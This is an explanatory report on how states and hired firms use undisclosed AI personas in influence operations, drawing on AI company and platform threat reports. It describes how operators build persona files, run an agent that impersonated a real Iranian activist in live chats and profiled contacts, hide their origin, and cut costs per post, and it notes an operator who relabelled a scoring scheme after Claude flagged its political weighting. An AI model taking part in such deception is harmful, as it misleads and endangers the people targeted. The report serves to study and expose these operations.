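# Governments' use of undisclosed AI personas in influence operations

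## What is an undisclosed AI persona, and when does it count as a state's?

An AI persona is an invented or impersonated person whose profile, words, face or voice comes wholly or partly from an AI system. The persona is undisclosed if its audience does not learn that the person is artificial, or does not learn who is behind it. Governments, and firms working for them, use such personas to pose as commenters, journalists, experts or activists before foreign and domestic audiences. False identities are much older than AI, but language models (AI systems that produce text) have reduced the labour of running them. One operator can now write for many invented people, in languages the operator barely knows.

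Dr Manuel Godsin is a typical undisclosed AI persona. His byline appears on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites, and his author biography lists a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". Investigators at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, searched for him in the university's library and Norway's national research database and found nothing. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated articles that were published under Godsin's name and sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager. OpenAI did not say who the manager worked for.

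Some similar practices fall outside the definition. A state broadcaster that publishes under its own name does not conceal who is publishing, even when AI writes the copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used the company's Claude models much like a sub-editor for the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT. One of them also supplied the material to a Telegram channel that passed for independent, and that use did involve concealment. Viewers of a labelled AI newsreader on a state channel know that the newsreader is artificial and whose channel it is. A bot that only reposts other accounts' messages has no biography and does not claim to be anyone.

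Deepfakes, AI-made recordings of real people, are harder to classify. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) gives the example of a crude video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video was a single forged statement by a well-known person. An impersonation becomes a persona when operators sustain it and use it to interact with people. In a case that Anthropic tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group, operators had an AI agent read some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts.

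### Influence operations and inauthentic behaviour

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and colleagues use a similar definition and stress that it applies whoever the sender is and whether or not the message is true. Much of the material in these operations is accurate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes operators in China who posed as Americans and posted complaints about electricity bills alongside links to genuine news stories about the power grid.

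Personas often come with a front organisation, which is an invented or copied think tank, news outlet or charity that lends them credibility. Godsin's was his centre, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a larger one, the "International Burke Institute", whose website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

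Social media companies use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it would act against such networks "whether foreign or domestic, state or non-state". Under its current policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, an operation counts only if false identities are central to it and its operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Content and ideology are not part of the test. The term only partly overlaps with "influence operation". For example, a lone invented professor who places opinion pieces in newspapers is part of an influence operation, but there may be no network of accounts for a platform to remove.

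Meta uses "foreign interference" only for networks whose operators are in a different country from their audience. This definition relies on the operators' location, which is a poor guide to who is behind a network. Read literally, it excludes a network that a local agency runs for a foreign government.

### Directed, linked or aligned

Three labels describe an operation's relation to a state, and each requires less evidence than the one before. An operation is *state-directed* if a state ordered it, which takes evidence of the orders themselves, such as a tasking document or proof that officials commissioned the work. It is *state-linked* if the operators have ties to a state, which takes evidence of who they are and whom they work for. It is *state-aligned* if the content serves a state's interests, and the posts alone are enough evidence of that.

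The 2026 company reports contain cases at each level. Anthropic tied one campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, partly because the operator's standing instructions named senior officials as recipients of the work. OpenAI linked another account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI said only that a third group, whose prompts were full of Chinese police vocabulary, was probably supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, because the operators' employer remained unknown.

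Content that matches a government's interests is weak evidence of state involvement, because private citizens can sincerely want what a government wants. A man in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news for the Awami League, a party then out of power, also published stories that happened to suit India. Anthropic found no sign that any state directed or paid him. The Atlantic Council (2021) excludes cases of mere alignment by defining a geopolitical influence operation as one that a state coordinates or supports.

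The published labels are also applied loosely. Anthropic calls the content of one radio operation in the Central African Republic "state-aligned" and, in the next sentence, calls the operation "state-directed". It also labels three Iranian operations "state-aligned", although it traced each to someone working within or on behalf of a named state propaganda body, which is a clear link to the state. In domestic operations, it is also hard to tell a ruling party from a government. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports on networks in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia that Meta tied jointly to "ruling parties and governments".

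Influence-for-hire firms, private companies that run operations for clients, make the levels even harder to tell apart because investigators may identify the firm but not its client. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency whose political line changed depending on who was paying. The sites carried 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to its government, and Anthropic suspected a customer with a stake in that country's conflict with Rwanda. It could not confirm one, and it found no evidence that any government had directed the work. In the electricity-bill case, OpenAI said the operators were probably staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients, but this does not establish which posts, if any, those governments ordered.

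The accounts used in an operation may themselves have been bought from someone else. Jacob Wallis, writing in a collection introduced by Jackson and Smith (2022), describes Twitter accounts that had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and then, in coordination, switched to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. His team's hypothesis was that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought them on the influence-for-hire market. A sensible rule is to treat a government's paid order as state direction, even when a company carries it out. If a firm has government customers but no such order is known, the rule would treat this only as a link to the state.

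### The Breakout Scale

Knowing who runs an operation does not show how far it spread. Some personas are never deployed. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts in a surveillance vendor's files but did not conclude that anyone had used them. For personas that do go online, investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo first published with the Brookings Institution in 2020 and explained again in his essay for the Jackson and Smith collection. The scale rates an operation by how many communities saw its content and on how many platforms, a term that here includes newspapers and celebrities' public statements. The examples below are Nimmo's.

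| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost each other and that nobody else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually got no response |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts in late 2020 |
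| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity, politicians included | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | A direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by Indian Chronicles, a fifteen-year influence operation |

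The scale measures an operation's potential impact. Nimmo reasons that an operation fails if nobody sees it, but that being seen is not enough for it to succeed, and that finding out whether it changed anything takes far more data than investigators have while it is running. A large following does not raise an operation's category if the followers already agree with its message.

Nimmo also recommends rating moments rather than whole campaigns. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 was a Category Two moment. It appeared on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and through a cluster of Twitter accounts that amplified only each other. Another Spamouflage video reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. A single rating for a long campaign therefore usually reflects its most successful moment. OpenAI rates the Godsin operation at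 the low end of Category Four because newspapers' websites carried its articles, although its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

AI companies now rate their own cases, and not always by Nimmo's criteria. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it also reported no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them, which makes the operation a Category Two by Nimmo's definition. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale itself suits operations that seek virality but is less suited to others. For example, Anthropic put the cloned Iranian activist operation in Category Two, but a persona talking privately with a dissident's friends can do harm without an audience.

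### From troll farms to language models

Before AI, running a persona required people. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known "troll farm", employed staff to pose as Black Americans and as conservative activists and to message members of both groups directly. It was difficult to produce posts in volume this way. Goldstein and colleagues recount that between 2014 and 2016, political operatives often used automated accounts to make topics trend, but these accounts were easy to find because they kept posting the same text. Twitter adjusted its trending algorithm, and some well-resourced state operators moved to fewer, better-developed characters.

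Longer writing was even harder to fake. Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center under the bylines of invented journalists, until these personas began to plagiarise one another and an editor who had received a submission became suspicious. Operators tied to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were writing for. Some of them looked into their employers, which exposed that operation too.

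Operators first used AI to make faces for their personas. From about 2019 they could give each account a computer-generated portrait, so a search for the original photograph would find nothing. The early portraits came from generative adversarial networks, pairs of programs in which one generates faces and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. These networks rendered glasses and backgrounds poorly. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) compares the early portraits with pictures from Midjourney, a newer image generator that renders believable settings and lets the user change the frames of the glasses.

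Words followed. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments to a public consultation in Idaho that GPT-2, an early language model, had written in the voice of ordinary citizens. In a later survey, volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Goldstein and colleagues cite the episode in their January 2023 forecast, which grew out of a 2021 workshop with 30 specialists and a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They sorted their predictions under three heads:

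- *Actors.* Lower costs would draw in more propagandists, and hired firms that automated their writing would gain an edge.
- *Behaviour.* Campaigns would grow in scale, costly tactics such as personalised messages would become cheap, and new ones such as one-to-one chat would appear.
- *Content.* Messages would become more credible and persuasive, especially from operators who knew little of the target's language or culture, and harder to discover because no two need be alike.

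A language model can make posts cheaper to produce even if most of its drafts are unusable. Suppose an operator earns *w* an hour, can write *h* posts or check *r* machine drafts in that time, and finds a share *p* of the drafts usable. A post written by hand costs *w/h*. If the model costs almost nothing to run, a post made with it costs *w/(r × p)*, which is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds *h/r*. An operator who can write 10 posts or check 100 drafts an hour therefore saves money once more than one draft in ten is usable.

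The first evidence from an AI company came sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations, run from Russia, China and Iran and by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* called it the first major move of this kind by an AI company rather than a social media platform. The operators used ChatGPT to make up names and biographies for accounts, and to produce more text with fewer language errors than they could have alone. None of the five operations rated above Category Two.

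The 2023 forecast was right that influence operations would produce more content in cleaner language, that hired firms would automate their work, and that AI personas would hold one-to-one conversations. The companies' reports do not yet show the gain in persuasion it also predicted. A list of discovered operations cannot show whether the others have become harder to discover.

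## How is an AI persona built and run?

An AI persona goes through much the same stages as a troll farm's hand-run accounts. It starts with a client's brief and an invented identity, followed by a period of ordinary-looking activity. Then it posts, replies and sometimes talks to people privately, while its operators report to whoever pays them. AI can now do part of the work at every stage, but in the operations that AI companies have exposed, people still set the aims, took on the clients and judged the results.

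### The brief

OpenAI found two sets of instructions from an operation it named "Trolling Stone", which defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian "cult leader" under arrest in Argentina. The operation's ChatGPT users probably worked from five countries, and the activity in Pakistan had links to a for-hire actor. OpenAI did not tie any of these users to a government. The user in Pakistan received one set of instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The other set, which a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate into English, gave the expected number of posts and explained how to make the accounts look convincing. The operation used AI here for clerical work, translating instructions and helping a subcontractor turn them into a routine.

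People usually decide on the message before they use an AI model. In a Kenyan campaign that praised a cabinet secretary, one operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, then asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look spontaneous. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands.

Sellers of influence operations also write briefs. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram channel, asked for an English translation of a list of services for clients. The list included managed X and Telegram accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched these pitches, so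 they are evidence of what Rybar hoped to sell.

Yayboke argues in *Channeling Augustus* that AI agents (models connected to tools that let them act as well as write) help most with choosing whom to address and when. They can find where an audience talks, keep the list of sources current and flag a good moment to post, while people check the sources. Yayboke, who is chief operating officer of the AI company FilterLabs.AI, wants the United States to use agents this way abroad.

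### A name, a face and a past

The description of a political persona can be very short. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) describes each of its eight test personas by ideology, communication style, tone, readiness to agree or disagree, age and gender. Operators who want a persona to pass for a real person add a name, a picture and a career. The French advertising agency credited the articles on its invented news sites to reporters who did not exist, and many of its 250-odd commenting accounts had AI-generated photographs. An operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin (MEK), the exiled Iranian opposition group, animated its AI-made faces and gave them Persian voices, so that average-looking Iranians seemed to endorse the MEK leader's programme.

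AI can write a persona's biography in seconds, but a new account still has no history. Trolling Stone's six Facebook pages posed as Argentine news outlets, and the operators had registered them all within two days. One page listed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's page information placed its administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Operators can buy an older page instead, but its previous name can remain visible. A page called "Kenya Watchtower", which carried content from the operation behind the invented Dr Godsin, had previously been called "Farmtown5", and anyone could look up the change.

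*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) also points out that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and that the resulting factual and cultural errors can expose a persona. The shortage of data behind these errors also weakens automated moderation in those languages, so it is unclear whether operators or moderators benefit more. Operators can also hire a local person to correct the text.

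### Instructions and memory

A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions, so operators describe the persona in a file that their software sends to the model with each request. The file may cover who the persona is, what it believes, which words it avoids and what it has already said. Anthropic's 2026 cases include lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, which operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. People who shared such files could produce matching content without being in contact.

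Olejnik tested how well language models keep to a written persona. Four models small enough to run on a good home computer, the largest with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), replied to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models answered either the opening post or, in a second condition, the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which they had to argue against. Another locally run model scored each of the 11,520 replies for style, tone and political stance.

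The persona's description explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, which suggests that an operator who loses one model can reuse the description with another. Having to argue back made the replies more ideological and more often extreme, which is a problem for an operator who wants a persona to stay moderate. Olejnik also suggests that unusual consistency across very different conversations could give a persona away. No human rated the replies, and the model that judged them was a version of one of the four being tested, so the experiment does not show that a reader would have believed any of these personas were real people.

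### The March 2025 network

The operators that OpenAI exposed in 2024 used ChatGPT mainly to produce text. Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described an influence-for-hire network whose operators also used Claude to decide what each account should do.

The network ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Its operators kept a structured record of each persona's political leanings and past activity. When given a real user's post, Claude chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments, using the persona's voice and language.

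This replaced part of an account manager's job as well as a writer's. An account that only promotes one message looks suspicious, so somebody has to decide how often it should do something else. Across 100 accounts, that means many small decisions, which used to require staff.

The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral, and the operators seemed to prefer a long, moderate presence to brief attention. People still designed the service and set the political aims. Anthropic considered the pattern consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that a state was behind it.

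### Early activity, posts and replies

New accounts that start with propaganda are easy to spot, so operators first use them for ordinary activity, and AI can generate this filler at almost no cost. A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian politics managed about a thousand fake X accounts and had each one behave like a normal user for a while before using it in the operation. The MEK-aligned operation's first Instagram posts avoided naming the group. Trolling Stone's pages ran short items of general Argentine news.

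Timing is harder to disguise. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone for each region, but the shared schedule helped show that one organisation was behind all the sites.

Most of Trolling Stone's comments appeared under articles the operation had generated, so its personas were largely talking to each other. Elsewhere, they commented mainly on the pages of *Rolling Stone* Argentina, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". They attacked the magazine's coverage under posts about music, where another user once replied "eh????". Some comments cited an article that apparently refuted the magazine. It carried the byline of a seemingly Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited it with ChatGPT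 the day before publication. The operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, though regional news sites carried some of its articles.

Operators often edit drafts to remove signs of machine writing, and this editing introduces new errors. After one such edit, a Ghanaian news site published a garbled sentence.

### Live conversation: the MEK-aligned operation

The MEK's operators shared an AI agent, built on Claude, that they called "Viktor". They collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The MEK is not a government, but a state could use the same method.

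One agent imitated a real activist using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. After it had read them, the operators told it in Persian that it was now the activist. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts the agent talked with did not realise that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The network used the conversations to gather information as well as to persuade. It drew on 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Contacts who thought they were confiding in a fellow activist were supplying material for these profiles.

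Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory as base data for the others. People still managed much of the work. A committee approved content, correctors passed drafts up to managers, and the operators repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". At least four of the operators worked for official media of the MEK's political front. Anthropic thought the operation was probably directed centrally but could not verify to what extent.

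Anthropic does not say whether the committee approved individual chat messages. These are the hardest to review, because a friend expects an answer within minutes. The method also requires a target who has written a lot in public, and even from 8,400 posts an agent could not learn what two friends had said to each other in person. Humans were more directly involved in the conversation in a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI exposed. An automated chatbot posing as a receptionist made first contact, and human operators using ChatGPT joined in once the target had moved to Telegram.

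### Reports to managers

Operators also use AI for administrative work. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. The operator of a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft a scoring scheme for staff articles and a three-strike dismissal procedure, then asked it which employees to keep. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and continued.

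These reports are a poor guide to influence, and a contractor whose client counts posts has little reason to do more than produce them. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that tracked the likes and views its fake accounts generated, and it recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and even accurate totals can rise without any voter reading the posts. OpenAI judged that Trolling Stone also seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement.

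### What would 300 personas cost?

Suppose an operator runs 300 personas, about as many accounts as the UAE-directed operation ran alongside its standing instruction file, and gives each the Trolling Stone quota of 20 posts a day. That makes 6,000 posts a day. The combination is hypothetical, since OpenAI did not say how many accounts Trolling Stone had. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

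- Half of the model's drafts are usable, so it writes 12,000 a day.
- For each draft it reads 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), which cover the persona file, the instructions and the post to answer.
- Each draft is 100 tokens long, and the model does no separate reasoning first.
- The operator pays list prices, without discounts for batches or repeated input.

The model therefore reads 24 million tokens and writes 1.2 million a day. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so the daily cost is 24 × $4 + 1.2 × $20 = $120. Anthropic forbids this use of its models, and its prices are used here only as an example of market prices.

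*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of human-written posts from press reports on Russian operations between 2014 and 2022. The reports implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour. Treating every value in those ranges as equally likely, Musser estimated an average cost of $0.44 a post. At those quotas, writing 6,000 posts in one eight-hour shift would take 30 to 150 people.

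| Method | Cost per day | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers, Musser's average | $2,640 | $0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, nobody checking | $3 | $0.0005 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, nobody checking | $60 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, nobody checking | $120 | $0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, nobody checking | $240 | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a person checking every draft | $1,176 | $0.20 |

The last row is based on a person checking drafts five times as fast as they could write them, which is within Musser's range of two to ten times. Checking then costs $1,056 a day, almost nine times as much as the model. Compared with using human writers, an operator saves about 55 per cent with full human review and at least 90 per cent without it. Operators therefore have a financial incentive to stop checking, even though this lets through more of the mistakes described above.

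Musser's own results were similar. Using a model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and if three-quarters were usable, it saved roughly $3 million over ten million tweets. Musser priced GPT-4 at $60 per million tokens, whereas Haiku 5.5 now generates a million for 50 cents. The lower price barely changes the conclusion, because labour already made up most of the cost in 2023.

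The human figures are the weakest part of the comparison. 6,000 posts would cost about $340 a day with the lowest wage and the highest quota, and about $11,400 with the highest wage and the lowest quota. Current wages may be higher than both of those wages. The model's cost also depends on the assumptions. Opus would cost $360 a day if it produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each draft.

The table leaves out the cost of maintaining the accounts, which Musser notes is often higher than the cost of the content. At Sonnet's price, writing for one persona costs about $6 a month, so the account is the larger expense if its phone numbers, internet connections and replacements after bans cost more than that.

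### What would a swarm add?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the remaining human work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memory, pursue shared aims while varying their wording, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

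Their argument starts from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The authors put this down partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, who could try only a few approaches. They list five advances that would lift those limits:

- One operator could coordinate thousands of personas.
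- Agents could map social networks and work their way into receptive communities.
- Varied, human-like behaviour would defeat detectors that look for copied text and synchronised posting.
- Agents could run millions of small tests and spread whichever version worked best.
- Personas could stay in a community for years, shifting its norms and language.

They most fear a false consensus. People are influenced by what others seem to think, and they give more weight to a view when it seems to come from many independent people than when one person repeats it. The article also cites laboratory experiments in which language models shifted people's deeply held beliefs.

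A shortage of labour may not have been what held earlier operations back. If their accounts had no audience, cheaper and better posts would not have helped. Evidence from OpenAI's 2026 cases suggests that audience was the problem, as the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues would answer that AI agents can build a following over time. That is plausible, but none of the operations described here did it on a large scale.

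Several parts of a swarm already exist in real operations:

| Feature of a swarm | Seen in real operations? |
|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | Yes, in the March 2025 network and the MEK-aligned operation |
| Shared aim, varied wording | Yes, for example on the French agency's news sites |
| Several platforms | Yes, in most of these cases |
| Real-time adaptation | Partly. In the March 2025 network the model reacted to individual posts, but there is no sign that it tested messages and changed strategy |
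| Little human oversight | Partly. The MEK-aligned agent could work without direction in each session, but a committee approved content |

The complete system has so far run only in simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network of up to 100,000 agents. Some play ordinary users, and others play influence operators who take guidance from a hidden manager agent. The software runs each campaign through ten phases and compares the users' "beliefs" with those in a matching run without the operators. The simulation shows that software can coordinate a campaign at this size and trace each recorded change in belief back to a post. But before each run, the researchers set the rule for how a post changes a belief, and they make no claim about real-world persuasion.

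In 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels: AI-assisted writing, coordinated personas under human direction, agents that adapt with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. The Kenyan tweets belong on the first level and the French agency's accounts on the second. The March 2025 network and the MEK-aligned operation fall between the second and the third. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to remain the more immediate danger, because local people can supply established accounts and credibility that a new persona lacks.

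## How are these operations found, and what do the published reports leave out?

Most public knowledge of AI personas comes from the companies whose products the operators used. To attribute an operation to a state, an investigator has to show that the accounts are connected, find out who runs them and who employs those people, and establish whether a government is paying. Different investigators hold the evidence for each step, and they rarely pool all of it.

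### What each investigator can see

An AI company can read the operators' prompts, the files they upload and the drafts they get back. Operators are often unusually frank with the AI because they do not expect anyone else to read what they type. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and registered with foreign phone numbers. Yet they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were, and some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Anthropic then checked these details against public sources.

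Operators also exaggerate. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russians who used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about a campaign in Latin America. OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They also said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive nationalist leader. That claim was at least partly true, because a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event.

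An AI company sees little of the work that operators do without its model. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees wrote much of the research for the same campaign's front organisation, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it. Operators also divide their work between different companies' models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be other companies' video generators. If operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can see how they use it.

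Social media platforms have data on accounts, such as where people log in, which devices they share and how they pay for advertisements. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company used behavioural and technical signals of this kind to find the networks it removed, all of which used generative AI in some form. Platform staff cannot read the operators' prompts, and they usually see only what happens on their own service.

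Outside researchers work from public posts, website registrations and archived pages. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, was the first to draw attention to a fictitious polling institute aimed at Moldova. Meta later traced the institute to a Russian public relations firm and ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. Researchers now have less access to data. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

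Court cases and leaks can provide the evidence of contracts, staff and orders needed to call an operation state-directed, but such evidence is rare and tends to arrive late. In September 2024 the US Justice Department applied to seize 32 internet domains used in Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for copying the websites of real newspapers. The department published internal planning documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, with its application. Meta had publicly named the agency two years earlier but had no comparable documents to show.

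### The Burke Institute, from first lead to ban

The investigation that OpenAI published on 25 August 2026 began with AI-written social media posts. A group of ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Russian but mostly asked for comments in English, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. They used VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from Russia. OpenAI's investigators found the comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many of them promoted the International Burke Institute, the front organisation that listed Fukuyama and Chomsky among its experts.

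Two of the users also worked on Telegram channels. One wrote German posts attacking Ukraine and the EU. The other made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. One supposedly American channel offered readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

ChatGPT had not written the articles on the Institute's website, so the investigators had to rely on public evidence. They sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copies. One copy, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of its real authors was Kate Hooper, a migration researcher. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the sample. If the choice was random, probably between 82 and 98 per cent of all such articles were copies.

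OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to Meta, which removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Together these had only a few hundred followers, although the operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, partly in Guatemalan quetzales. Meta also found videos in which invented analysts and former officials with AI-generated faces spoke to the camera. The operators had also uploaded fake papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting sites.

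Several clues pointed to Russia:

| Clue | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Russian, sent through VPNs | Russian speakers were hiding their location | Where they were and who employed them |
| "The Svetofor coalition", in an article about Germany's "traffic-light" government | Someone machine-translated the article from a Slavic language | Which language, since several share the word |
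| A "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia | The content was state-aligned | Whether any state was involved |
| Meta's finding of links to people in Russia | The operators' location | What the links were, since Meta did not publish them |

The prompts and the translation error are better clues than the index because the operators had no reason to fake them and had tried to remove such traces from their posts.

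The Institute denied the accusations. The Jerusalem Post quoted it as saying that it operated in Israel, published original research and kept an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". It argued that other people's use of its name or publications "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation". That is reasonable as a response to the social media posts, since anyone can promote a think tank. An open library might explain why the site carried copied articles, but not why some of them named the wrong authors.

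Journalists and scholars confirmed that the list of experts was false. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted Susan Ariel Aaronson, a listed professor, who said she had no connection with the Institute. Two other listed experts had died before it existed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt added that at least three of the Council's current and former experts were listed and had never heard of the Institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. None of these checks tested the link to Russia.

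The two companies also differ on who created the Institute. Meta wrote that the operation had fabricated it. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the Institute at conferences and in article submissions. It said it could not determine how these people, the Institute and the operators in Russia were related. Neither company named a Russian agency or contractor. The public evidence therefore supports calling the operation Russian-run and state-aligned, but not state-linked.

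### Who still publishes

The large companies differ in how often they report and what they count:

| Company | When it reports | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least four times in 2026: February, June, August and October | Selected cases, usually with a Breakout Scale rating |
| Anthropic | September 2026, after three reports in 2025 | Selected cases, often with numbers of fake accounts or websites |
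| Meta | March and August 2026 | Accounts, followers and advertising money for each network, and networks by country |
| Google | Quarterly in 2025 | Closures of YouTube channels and other accounts, by country |
| Microsoft | Irregularly, plus an annual security report | Selected cases |
| TikTok | A running list in 2025 | Accounts and followers for each network |
| X | No regular reports on named state operations since Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 | Suspensions for manipulation and spam of every kind |

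OpenAI now tends to publish shorter reports more often. Its June 2025 report covered ten cases, whereas those of June, August and October 2026 covered one or two operations each. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covered the Russian campaign in Latin America and a set of invented Iranian journalists. Anthropic went ten months without a full threat report, then published one covering seven kinds of misuse.

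Meta used to publish a threat report every quarter. In August 2025 it announced a change of format, and the next report did not appear until December. It now publishes two a year, and they cover other subjects as well as influence operations. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, includes drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

Microsoft's findings often reach the public through other people's summaries. For example, *State of Narrative Attack* (2026), a quarterly survey by the vendor AI Uniti, cites Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center for a count of more than 1,000 synthetic videos from one operation in one quarter.

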